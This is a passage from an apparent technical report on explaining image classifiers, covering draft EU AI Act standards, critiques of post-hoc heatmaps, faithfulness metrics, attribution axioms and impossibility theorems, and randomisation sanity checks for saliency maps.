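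ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, covers the objectives of explainability and methods for achieving them. It describes the methods by what different stakeholders want from an explanation and where in the life cycle they apply. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still developing or when they lack the agreement for a full international standard. A company can use it to justify a choice of method, but following it does not give the legal benefit that following a harmonised European standard would.

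A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume compliance with the articles it covers unless they can show otherwise. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing such standards for the AI Act, and the relevant draft here is prEN 18229. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described Part 1 as a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, Part 1 of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging, with transparency in Part 2 and human oversight in Part 3. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, still refers readers to Part 1 for human oversight.

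The logging part follows Article 12 closely. It has clauses on events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events for monitoring after release and by the deployer. None of its headings mentions explanations. Part 3 is more relevant. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has a clause on interpretation tools and output support for the people who oversee a system, another on testing for automation bias, and separate ones on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It also lists reaction time under risk management. If the final standard keeps the clause on automation bias, providers may have to study whether people can oversee the system, and they could not do that by inspecting heatmaps.

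All three parts were still drafts in the autumn of 2026. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) records that Part 1 entered enquiry, the round of public comment and voting by national bodies, on 28 May 2026, and marks it as not harmonised. DIN published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists all three parts as under development in its *Fiche technique AI Act standards*. After a standard is published, the European Commission still reviews whether to list it in the Official Journal, as its *General FAQ* explains.

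The drafts may also become standards with known faults. Under an exceptional measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced in October, an AI standard can skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive, and comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. A vague clause on interpretation tools could therefore end up in the first edition even if reviewers objected to it. A positive enquiry is not certain, though. According to ETUC, the draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed to get the required approval in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The Luxembourg list shows that it has since appeared as a standard.

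| Document | Issuer and date | Status | What it asks of an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU, 2024, amended July 2026 | Binding; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Deployers can interpret outputs; some affected people can obtain reasons |
| *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* | EU expert group, 2019 | Voluntary | Suitable, timely, adapted to the reader |
| *Four Principles* | NIST, 2021 | Voluntary | Present, understandable, accurate; system stays within its limits |
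| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST, 2023 | Voluntary | Shows how and why the system reached its result |
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | EASA, 2024 | Guidance; formal proposal in November 2025 | Reliable, relevant, at the right moment |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | ISO and IEC, 2025 | Published technical specification | Method suited to the stakeholder's objective |
| prEN 18229, Parts 1 to 3 | CEN and CENELEC, 2026 | Drafts, none harmonised | Part 3 has clauses on interpretation tools and automation bias |

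The documents agree that explanations should suit their readers, but only NIST explicitly requires, as a separate principle, that they also be correct. None sets a minimum score for passing. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications for ways to score AI systems against the seven EU requirements. It found a developed set of metrics for fairness but could offer only starting points for the other six, including transparency. It concluded that standard criteria were needed but faced significant barriers. Certification schemes such as certAInty face the same difficulty. Corrêa and Mönig, whose catalogue treats transparency and explainability as one of six principles for certification, warn that minimum requirements always depend on the application, the level of risk and the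 people affected.

### The case against requiring explanations

Some critics think lawmakers have asked for the wrong thing. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be entirely faithful to the model, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Rudin also disputes that black boxes are generally more accurate, especially on tables of meaningful features such as age or number of previous convictions. For images, she shows heatmaps of a husky that look much alike whether they explain the label "husky" or "transverse flute". Knowing which part of an image a network uses, she says, tells a person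 little about how the network uses it. She wants developers to build models that are interpretable from the start, including prototype networks for images.

Even if the first point is right, heatmaps can still be useful for some purposes. A heatmap gives limited information about one prediction, and that information can be correct even if the heatmap doesn't reproduce the model. For example, a developer might only need to know that covering the ruler lowers the score. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and the model has to learn its own features. Some concept bottleneck models now classify everyday images very accurately, but they have problems such as leakage. If the law required them in place of post-hoc methods, testing would still be necessary, though it would have to check different things.

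In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam discuss a chest X-ray that a model labels as pneumonia, with a heatmap over part of one lung. The highlighted area contains some features that matter for the diagnosis and some that don't, and the map can't show which ones the model used. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume that the model used the features a doctor would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues conclude that current methods can't justify individual decisions to clinicians or patients, and that rigorous validation on data from inside and outside the hospital protects patients better. They still accept explanations as a tool for developers and auditors who examine a model's behaviour over many cases.

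Validation can miss a shortcut that also works on the test set. If dermatologists in both the training and test clinics lay rulers beside suspicious moles, relying on the rulers raises a classifier's accuracy in testing just as it did in training. Photographs without rulers would expose the shortcut, but someone must first suspect the rulers and collect those photographs. Faithful explanations can give testers a reason for that suspicion, and validation can then measure how much harm the shortcut does. The AI Act requires both declared accuracy and interpretable outputs, so a provider can use both methods but must still decide how to divide a limited testing budget between them.

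In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London questions whether medicine has ever met the standard that critics set for AI. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it works, and that the mechanism of lithium as a mood stabiliser remains uncertain. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also led doctors to use harmful ones. He argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, verifying that a result is accurate and reliable can matter more than explaining how it comes about. A rule that favours explainable systems over more accurate ones could lead to avoidable deaths in exchange for a reassurance that medicine doesn't otherwise require.

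The comparison with drugs holds only in part. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a classifier's inputs change when a clinic buys a new camera, and a trial under the old conditions may not cover the new ones. London could answer that this calls for monitoring accuracy, which needs no heatmap, and that seems right for many clinical uses. The argument is weaker where the person and the decision-maker want different things. A doctor and a patient both want the correct diagnosis, but a traveller flagged as suspicious by a border system gains nothing from learning that the system is right 94 per cent of the time, because the traveller's complaint is that it is wrong in this case. Article 86 happens to match this distinction fairly well, because it covers border control and policing and leaves out most medical devices.

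Together, the objections apply most strongly to showing an operator a heatmap for each case and treating that as oversight. They apply much less to using explanations to search for shortcuts before release, which Ghassemi and colleagues endorse, and hardly at all to keeping the records that an investigation needs.

### From the duty to a particular heatmap

Even a law that demands faithful explanations in so many words would leave the test open. Shanklin and colleagues examine several criteria that researchers use for faithfulness and show that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these criteria apply to an explanation that names a set $R$ of important features. Sufficiency measures how much of the score is lost if the model sees only $R$, and comprehensiveness how much is lost if $R$ is missing:

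$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=f_c(x)-f_c(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=f_c(x)-f_c(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $x^{R}$ is the input reduced to $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without $R$. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency loss and high comprehensiveness.

In a variation on the skin example, the two explanations differ. Suppose the lesion now extends over two patches and the classifier recognises it from either one. The classifier gives 0.80 for any part of the lesion without the ruler, 0.40 for the ruler alone, and 0.90 for any part of the lesion with the ruler. One explanation is the left half of the lesion, and the other is the ruler.

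| Explanation | Score with only this patch | Sufficiency loss | Score without this patch | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half of the lesion | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Ruler | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The left half of the lesion is a better explanation than the ruler by sufficiency, but it has no value by comprehensiveness because the right half can completely replace it, so the ruler ranks higher. Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such criteria needs a justification from the setting, including what the explanation claims, which institution uses it and what the rules are meant to protect. They apply this argument to a procedure that an American bank proposed for selecting the reasons in its adverse action notices. The procedure ranks possible notices by the average Shapley-type contribution of their reasons. The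 form and purpose of the notices support some of the choices made in designing the procedure and leave others unresolved.

Comprehensiveness is more useful than sufficiency for a developer looking for shortcuts in the skin classifier, because it reveals the ruler. Sufficiency could be more useful for a different purpose. Neither the AI Act nor NIST's principles specifies which to use. Article 13 of the Act requires that the deployer of a high-risk skin classifier be able to interpret its output. Whether a given Grad-CAM image makes that possible depends on how the classifier behaves and what the dermatologist can do with the image, and the Act provides no evidence about either.

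## What can be proved about explanation methods and their tests

Some properties of explanation methods can be proved from their formulas alone. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, including those not yet trained, but it doesn't show how often a problem occurs in practice.

### Axioms for attribution methods

An axiom is a property that an attribution method should have for every model and every image. Sundararajan and colleagues built Integrated Gradients around axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. For example, if a tester scrambles the pixels that a heatmap marks and the classifier's score drops, the heatmap may be right, or the classifier may be reacting to an image unlike anything in its training data.

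One such axiom is completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies because its attributions add up to the change in score. Another is linearity, which requires attributions to carry over when somebody combines two models. If $\phi_i(f)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for model $f$, then

$$\phi_i(af+bg)=a\,\phi_i(f)+b\,\phi_i(g)$$

If an explanation method is linear and a hospital averages the scores of five classifiers, the heatmap for the average score is the average of the five heatmaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) mentions such ensembles as a reason to want linearity.

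Sensitivity has two parts. Under part (a), if the image and the baseline differ in a single feature and get different scores, that feature must have a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this wherever the score has levelled off. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because features equal to the baseline get zero, so the remaining feature's attribution equals the whole change in score. Part (b), the dummy axiom, requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the model does not use. Whether Shapley values satisfy it depends on how the user handles hidden patches. If $v(S)$ is the expected score given the visible patches, a patch that the model does not use can still get a non-zero attribution, because seeing it helps to predict a neighbouring patch that the model uses.

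Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires attributions to depend only on the function from images to scores. Otherwise, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains, the attributions might carry information about the architecture. Grad-CAM cannot guarantee this because it uses the feature maps of one layer, which can differ between two networks that give identical scores for every image.

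Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman, from the economics of cost-sharing, to argue that these axioms lead to path methods, which collect gradients along a route from the baseline to the image. They prove that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features equally. They also point out that averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms, so the proof is not a reason to use Integrated Gradients alone. The Shapley calculation is such an average, and it gives different attributions from Integrated Gradients, as in the example of the smaller of two numbers.

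In the skin image with the lesion and the ruler, the misleading heatmap that assigned the whole 0.80 to the lesion satisfies completeness. The other axioms rule it out, because uncovering the patches in any order gives the lesion either 0.40 or 0.50, and no average of those values is 0.80. Any value from 0.40 to 0.50 is still possible unless the user also requires all orders to count equally. That requirement is a convention for dividing a joint effect, and nothing in the classifier corresponds to it.

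Even a method that meets the axioms can mislead a reader about the disease. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose a classifier judges how dark a lesion is and corrects for the lighting by subtracting the brightness of a patch of plain skin. The plain skin is not a sign of cancer, but the score depends on it, so a faithful heatmap should mark it. A reader would be wrong to treat that mark as a medical finding.

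### An impossibility theorem

Two of the axioms, completeness and linearity, together limit what a heatmap can reveal. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that any method satisfying both can fail to beat random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both. The result applies to characterising a model near a given input, finding spurious features, and working out what change would alter an outcome (recourse).

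The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about what happens when the image changes a little. For example, would the malignancy score rise if the ruler had slightly more contrast? A person sees the heatmap, but not the model, and answers by any rule they like. Let $p_{\text{yes}}$ be the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models for which the answer is yes, and $p_{\text{no}}$ its lowest chance among those for which it is no. Then

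$$p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

The argument requires the class of possible models to include some that behave one way near the image and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also lie outside the small region that the question is about, as a black image normally does.

A one-feature example shows why the theorem holds. Let $t$ be the contrast of the ruler, with $t=0$ in the baseline and $t=1$ in the photograph, and consider two models:

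$$P(t)=0.1+0.4\,t,\qquad Q(t)=0.1+0.625\,t-1.125\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.8)$$

Both models give 0.1 at the baseline and 0.5 for the photograph, so every complete method attributes 0.4 to the ruler in both cases. But at $t=1$, $P$ is still rising while $Q$, which peaked at $t=0.8$, is falling, so more contrast would raise $P$'s score and lower $Q$'s.

We can extend this to a whole image by adding the same function of all the other pixels to both $P$ and $Q$. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are linear, so the user can explain the two parts separately, and they satisfy the dummy axiom, so the ruler's part doesn't affect the other pixels' attributions. The two heatmaps are then identical everywhere. If a person who sees this heatmap answers "it would rise" with probability $p$, they are right about $P$ with probability $p$ and about $Q$ with probability $1-p$, which add up to 1.

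The theorem describes a worst case. Training may rarely produce a classifier that bends like $Q$ just before the image being explained, and the theorem doesn't rule out heatmaps that are informative for most real models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found near-random results on image data, so the problem isn't limited to specially constructed functions. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, RISE and Attention Rollout because they are not complete, but that isn't a reason to prefer them, since Rollout's values, for example, always add up to one, whatever the class score.

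Some questions about how a model responds to a change in a feature can still be answered. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives each feature its weight times its distance from the baseline, so dividing by the distance recovers the weight and with it the model's response to any change. The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, but it correctly gives any model's response to a very small change. Anyone who can run the model can also test a feature directly by changing it many times and recording the scores. The preprint *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) reports that such repeated evaluations can outperform complex attribution methods once the task is defined. But a tester has to suspect a feature before testing it. A heatmap can suggest which features to check, provided that the check itself uses the model.

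*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if some features carry nearly the same information. A complete ranking always decides which of two features matters more. Two neighbouring patches may both show the edge of a lesion, for example, and equally accurate versions of a classifier may rely mainly on one or on the other. A ranking that is faithful to each version has to change between them, so in an MLOps pipeline a heatmap can change after retraining even though neither the explainer nor the accuracy has got worse. The preprint's remedy is to average over many trained models and accept ties within a group of similar features. The preprint's proof is machine-checked, which guarantees the deduction but not that a given classifier meets the assumptions.

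### Three tests and how they disagree

If axioms can't settle whether a heatmap is faithful, somebody has to test it against the model's behaviour. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat a heatmap as a forecast of how the score will respond to changes in the image. Let $I$ be a random change, drawn from a distribution $\mu$ and subtracted from the image. Infidelity is the expected squared error of the forecast:

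$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f_c(x)-f_c(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The term $\phi^{\top}I$ multiplies each attribution by the size of the change to its feature and adds up the results. A lower value is better.

For the skin image, a visible patch has the value 1 and a removed patch has the value 0. The forecast is then the sum of the removed patches' attributions. The table compares three heatmaps. The one labelled "one at a time" comes from occlusion, which removes each patch separately and records the drop in the score.

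| Heatmap | Lesion, ruler | Drop forecast without ruler | Drop forecast without lesion | Drop forecast without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Shapley values | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Lesion only | 0.80, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *Actual drop* | | *0.40* | *0.50* | *0.80* |

Removing one patch at a time favours occlusion, which has no error in that test. If the tester removes both patches at once, the Shapley values have no error, but neither does the misleading "lesion only" heatmap. If all three removals are equally likely, the infidelity is about 0.002 for the Shapley values, 0.003 for occlusion and 0.083 for the "lesion only" heatmap.

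Yeh and colleagues prove the general version of this pattern. When the only change is from the image to a fixed baseline, an explanation has the lowest possible infidelity exactly when it satisfies completeness. The gradient has the lowest infidelity when the changes are vanishingly small and made to one feature at a time. Occlusion does when single features are removed, and the Shapley values do when random subsets are removed, weighted as in Kernel SHAP. So a developer who reports low infidelity without reporting the distribution $\mu$ may only have shown that the test resembles the method. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels takes away little information when their neighbours are still there.

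They also define max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the image changes by at most a small amount. It measures stability and is unrelated to the sensitivity axiom, despite the similar name. A method that returns the same heatmap for every image gets a perfect score, so stability is not a sufficient test on its own.

Sufficiency is the loss of score when the model sees only the marked features $R$, and comprehensiveness is the loss when $R$ is removed. Both use only the set $R$, such as the $k$ highest-ranked patches of a heatmap, and not the size of the attributions. Both come from work on text, where a tester can delete words. On images, the tester also has to choose a fill for the removed pixels.

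Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four features and a score of 20 for the full input, then compare three heatmaps using the same model and input for each test. In each test, $R$ consists of the two highest-ranked features.

| Heatmap | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
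|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each heatmap ranks first on one test, and the heatmap with zero infidelity ranks last on the other two. It correctly predicts that removing the first feature lowers the score by 12 points. But the first two features alone produce a score of only 1, because the first feature raises the score mainly in combination with the others. Dividing all the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking. The model also behaves reasonably, in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that rankings can reverse, and measurements on trained classifiers, described later, show how much such tests disagree in practice.

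In a smaller, invented example, an image has three patches, A, B and C. The classifier gives 0.60 for A alone, 0.40 for B alone, 0.65 for A with C, 0.80 for B with C, and 0.90 for all three. One explanation marks A and the other marks B.

| Marked patch | Score with only this patch | Sufficiency | Score without this patch | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
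| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Patch A does better on sufficiency because it is the stronger evidence by itself. But B and C together nearly make up for its absence, while B is harder to replace, so B does better on comprehensiveness. The reversal in the earlier example with the two halves of a lesion came from an exact duplicate, but here it happens without one. Infidelity cannot decide between them, because an explanation that only names a patch makes no numerical prediction.

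### The parts of a faithfulness test

To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues split a test into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, and $\nu$ determines which altered images $\omega$ the tester compares with the original. The rule $\ell$ judges the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the judgements into one number, usually by taking the mean. They rewrite eight published tests in this form and show that each keeps its original ranking of explanations. Five of them are:

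| Test | Comparisons | How each is judged | How they are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the image | Squared error of the forecast | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Actual drop paired with the sum of attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Marked features removed | Drop in score, larger is better | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only marked features kept | Drop in score, smaller is better | One comparison |
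| Insertion score | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image, step by step | Score, higher is better | Mean over the steps |

One of their conditions would be useful in any test protocol: when selecting comparisons, the tester may use no information about the model's scores beyond what the explanation and a reference declared in advance already contain. Otherwise a supplier could try many alterations and keep those that make the heatmap look good.

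Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness disagree because the idea of faithfulness is incompletely specified. In their view, everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but marking patch A could mean either that the score depends on A or that A is enough to support the score. In the example above, the evidence for these two claims differs. If they are right, the disagreement doesn't come from rival ideas of faithfulness, like those people have of fairness, or from errors in measuring the same quantity, as with two thermometers. Averaging several tests therefore wouldn't bring anyone closer to a true value.

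Shanklin and colleagues' diagnosis is persuasive for the tests they examine, but it follows partly from how they set up their framework. The framework admits only tests that judge a fixed model by its scores, which excludes tests that retrain the model without the marked features. It also excludes the view that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, which is a rival idea of faithfulness and not just a different specification. Concept bottleneck models are promoted mainly because they meet this condition. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to heatmaps and sets of marked features, and they accept that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, could count either as part of the specification or as measurement error.

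### What a requirement has to state

A law or contract that requires only "faithful" explanations therefore doesn't specify which test to use. In the three-patch example, a supplier who marked A could report sufficiency, a competitor who marked B could report comprehensiveness, and each could honestly claim that its explanation was the more faithful one.

The gap closes once somebody writes down what the explanation means. It could mean that covering the marked patch with the colour of the surrounding skin lowers the malignancy score by at least 0.20. If the scores in the example came from that fill, B would pass with a drop of 0.25 and A would fail with a drop of 0.10. It could instead mean that the marked patch alone keeps the score at 0.60 or above, in which case A would pass and B would fail. A third possible meaning is that the clinic would not have referred the patient without the marked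 patch. Neither patch would pass that test, because the score stays above the referral threshold of 0.60 whichever patch is missing.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such choices need not be arbitrary, because the setting can narrow them. Their only case study concerns adverse action notices in American lending, not images. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons given in these notices by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of features.

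The lending setting favours a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. One example in the official interpretation of the rules is a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows a reference close to the threshold, but its illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each feature.

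The setting gives less guidance on joint effects. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation gives the first two reasons 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting one then changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues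 leave the choice between these methods open.

There is less to base an explanation on in image classification than in credit scoring. A lender's features have names, an approved applicant is a natural reference for comparison, and an official text describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A photograph of a mole has no agreed counterpart that the clinic would narrowly have declined to refer, and black, blurred and copied-skin fills are all stand-ins for one. The AI Act doesn't specify which to use, so a provider would have to state and defend its claim, comparison and fill in its own technical file.

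## Experiments where the correct explanation is known

To judge whether a heatmap is correct, a tester needs to know which parts of an image the classifier relies on. This is usually unknown, because nobody chose those parts when the classifier was trained. Researchers therefore set up the model or the data so that they know part of the answer in advance. If they overwrite the weights with random numbers, a heatmap that reflects what the model learned has to change. If they paste a ruler onto every malignant image before training and confirm that the model relies on it, a faithful heatmap has to mark the ruler.

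A method that fails such an experiment is unsuitable for at least some uses. Passing shows much less, because the experiment covers only the case the researchers arranged.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a trained network, replaced the weights of its last layer with random values and recomputed the heatmap. They repeated this one layer down at a time until they had replaced everything the network had learned. This took 17 steps with Inception v3, a CNN trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothes. They compared the heatmaps using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 for identical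 pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The pictures from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but sets the negative ones to zero at every ReLU on the way back, which makes the pictures crisper. The pictures from Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed either. A developer who used either guided method on these networks could not have told a trained network from an untrained one by looking at the pictures.

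Grad-CAM's result depended partly on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that it passed, but by SSIM on the Inception network, its heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods did.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the Inception network had random weights, and rank correlation reflected this similarity when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and also found a correlation close to zero once the last layer was random.

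Suppose an attribution is the pixel value $x_i$ times a weight, and two networks have unrelated random weights $u_i$ and $v_i$. The signs of $x_iu_i$ and $x_iv_i$ agree only by chance, but the sizes $|x_i||u_i|$ and $|x_i||v_i|$ share the factor $|x_i|$, so bright pixels tend to stand out in both maps and black pixels are blank in both. On MNIST, where the background is black, the digit therefore appears in the heatmap whatever the weights are. A reviewer may take this as a sign that the network has learned to read digits.

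In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on them. Networks can only do this by memorising the labels, and their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The explanations from Gradients and Grad-CAM again changed. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for its class, and the digit's shape also stayed visible with Integrated Gradients.

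The heatmaps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues show how such outlines can arise without learning. In a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, then a ReLU, then a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the heatmap shows outlines even when the filter is random.

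### Objections to the randomisation test

An unchanged heatmap can be the fault of the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. The correct heatmap for a trained network marks the digit, and a random network may respond mainly to the digit too. They therefore propose to measure the effect of training over several tasks:

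$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \Pr(t\mid x)\,\bigl[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ a random network. The 2018 test is the special case with only the ordinary task. Yona and Greenfeld added another task. They removed the lower half of 50% of the digits and trained the network to tell whole digits from cut ones. For a whole digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation heatmap clearly differed from a random network's.

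So Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps do depend partly on the model. This means that a failure counts against a method only on images where a trained and a random network ought to get different heatmaps, such as those with more than one object. The dependence hardly helps someone debugging a classifier for photographs of single objects, where the heatmap may still look the same whatever the model has learned.

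Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One of the two factors in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method returns fresh random noise every time, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. The noise then gets a nearly perfect score, although it contains no information about the model. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look much like noise, which helps to explain why they did so well.

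Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful heatmap should not change completely when a model's top layers are randomised. The randomised model is $g_\theta(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower layers and $g_\theta$ is the random layers above them. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of plain skin, the score can't depend on that patch for any $\theta$, so a faithful heatmap leaves it blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations tend to persist too. Suppose one group of channels is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. By a theorem in the paper, if the next layer's weights are random, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more than the stronger group to a neuron in that layer.

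Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. The heatmap barely changed, which was faithful to the model because its output had not changed much either.

Binder and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test, but clearly better when they blurred the regions each method marked and recorded the drop in the classifier's score. They acknowledge that the result of the second test depends on what covers the regions, so the randomisation test may still have ranked the methods correctly. They conclude that randomisation can show whether the weights affect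 a heatmap at all, but can't be used to choose between two methods that both pass. In the version published the following year, they warn somewhat more mildly against treating the randomisation test as a primary criterion.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. To reduce noise, their "Smooth" version averages the heatmaps of at least 50 slightly altered copies of the image before the comparison. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that no trained layers remain below the random ones. After averaging, the gradient methods lost some of their advantage. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

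The "Efficient" version doesn't compare the two heatmaps with each other. It measures how complex each one is and computes the relative increase after all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original heatmap, $\hat e$ is the one from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the heatmap's values, which is low if most values fall into a few bins. Pure noise is equally complex for both networks, so it scores about zero instead of nearly perfect. The test requires only two heatmaps per image, which would suit a release gate. However, it relies on the assumption that a random network's heatmap should be more disordered, and the result can vary with the size of the object in the image.

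Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods, and the rankings differed considerably from those in the original test. Guided Backpropagation moved above plain gradients under the Efficient version. Random heatmaps generally ranked lower, as they should, but still slightly outscored Grad-CAM in some settings. To check the tests, the researchers disturbed the images or the weights slightly, which should not change a test's results, and then heavily, which should. On a scale where 1 is ideal, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the Efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. Each revised version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings, often by less than the margin of error.

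The explanations from all ten methods, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some extent when the weights were randomized, so Hedström and colleagues say they all pass the yes-or-no test. Guided Backpropagation had failed in the 2018 experiments. Anyone who uses this test as a release gate therefore has to specify how much change counts as a pass, and on which images.

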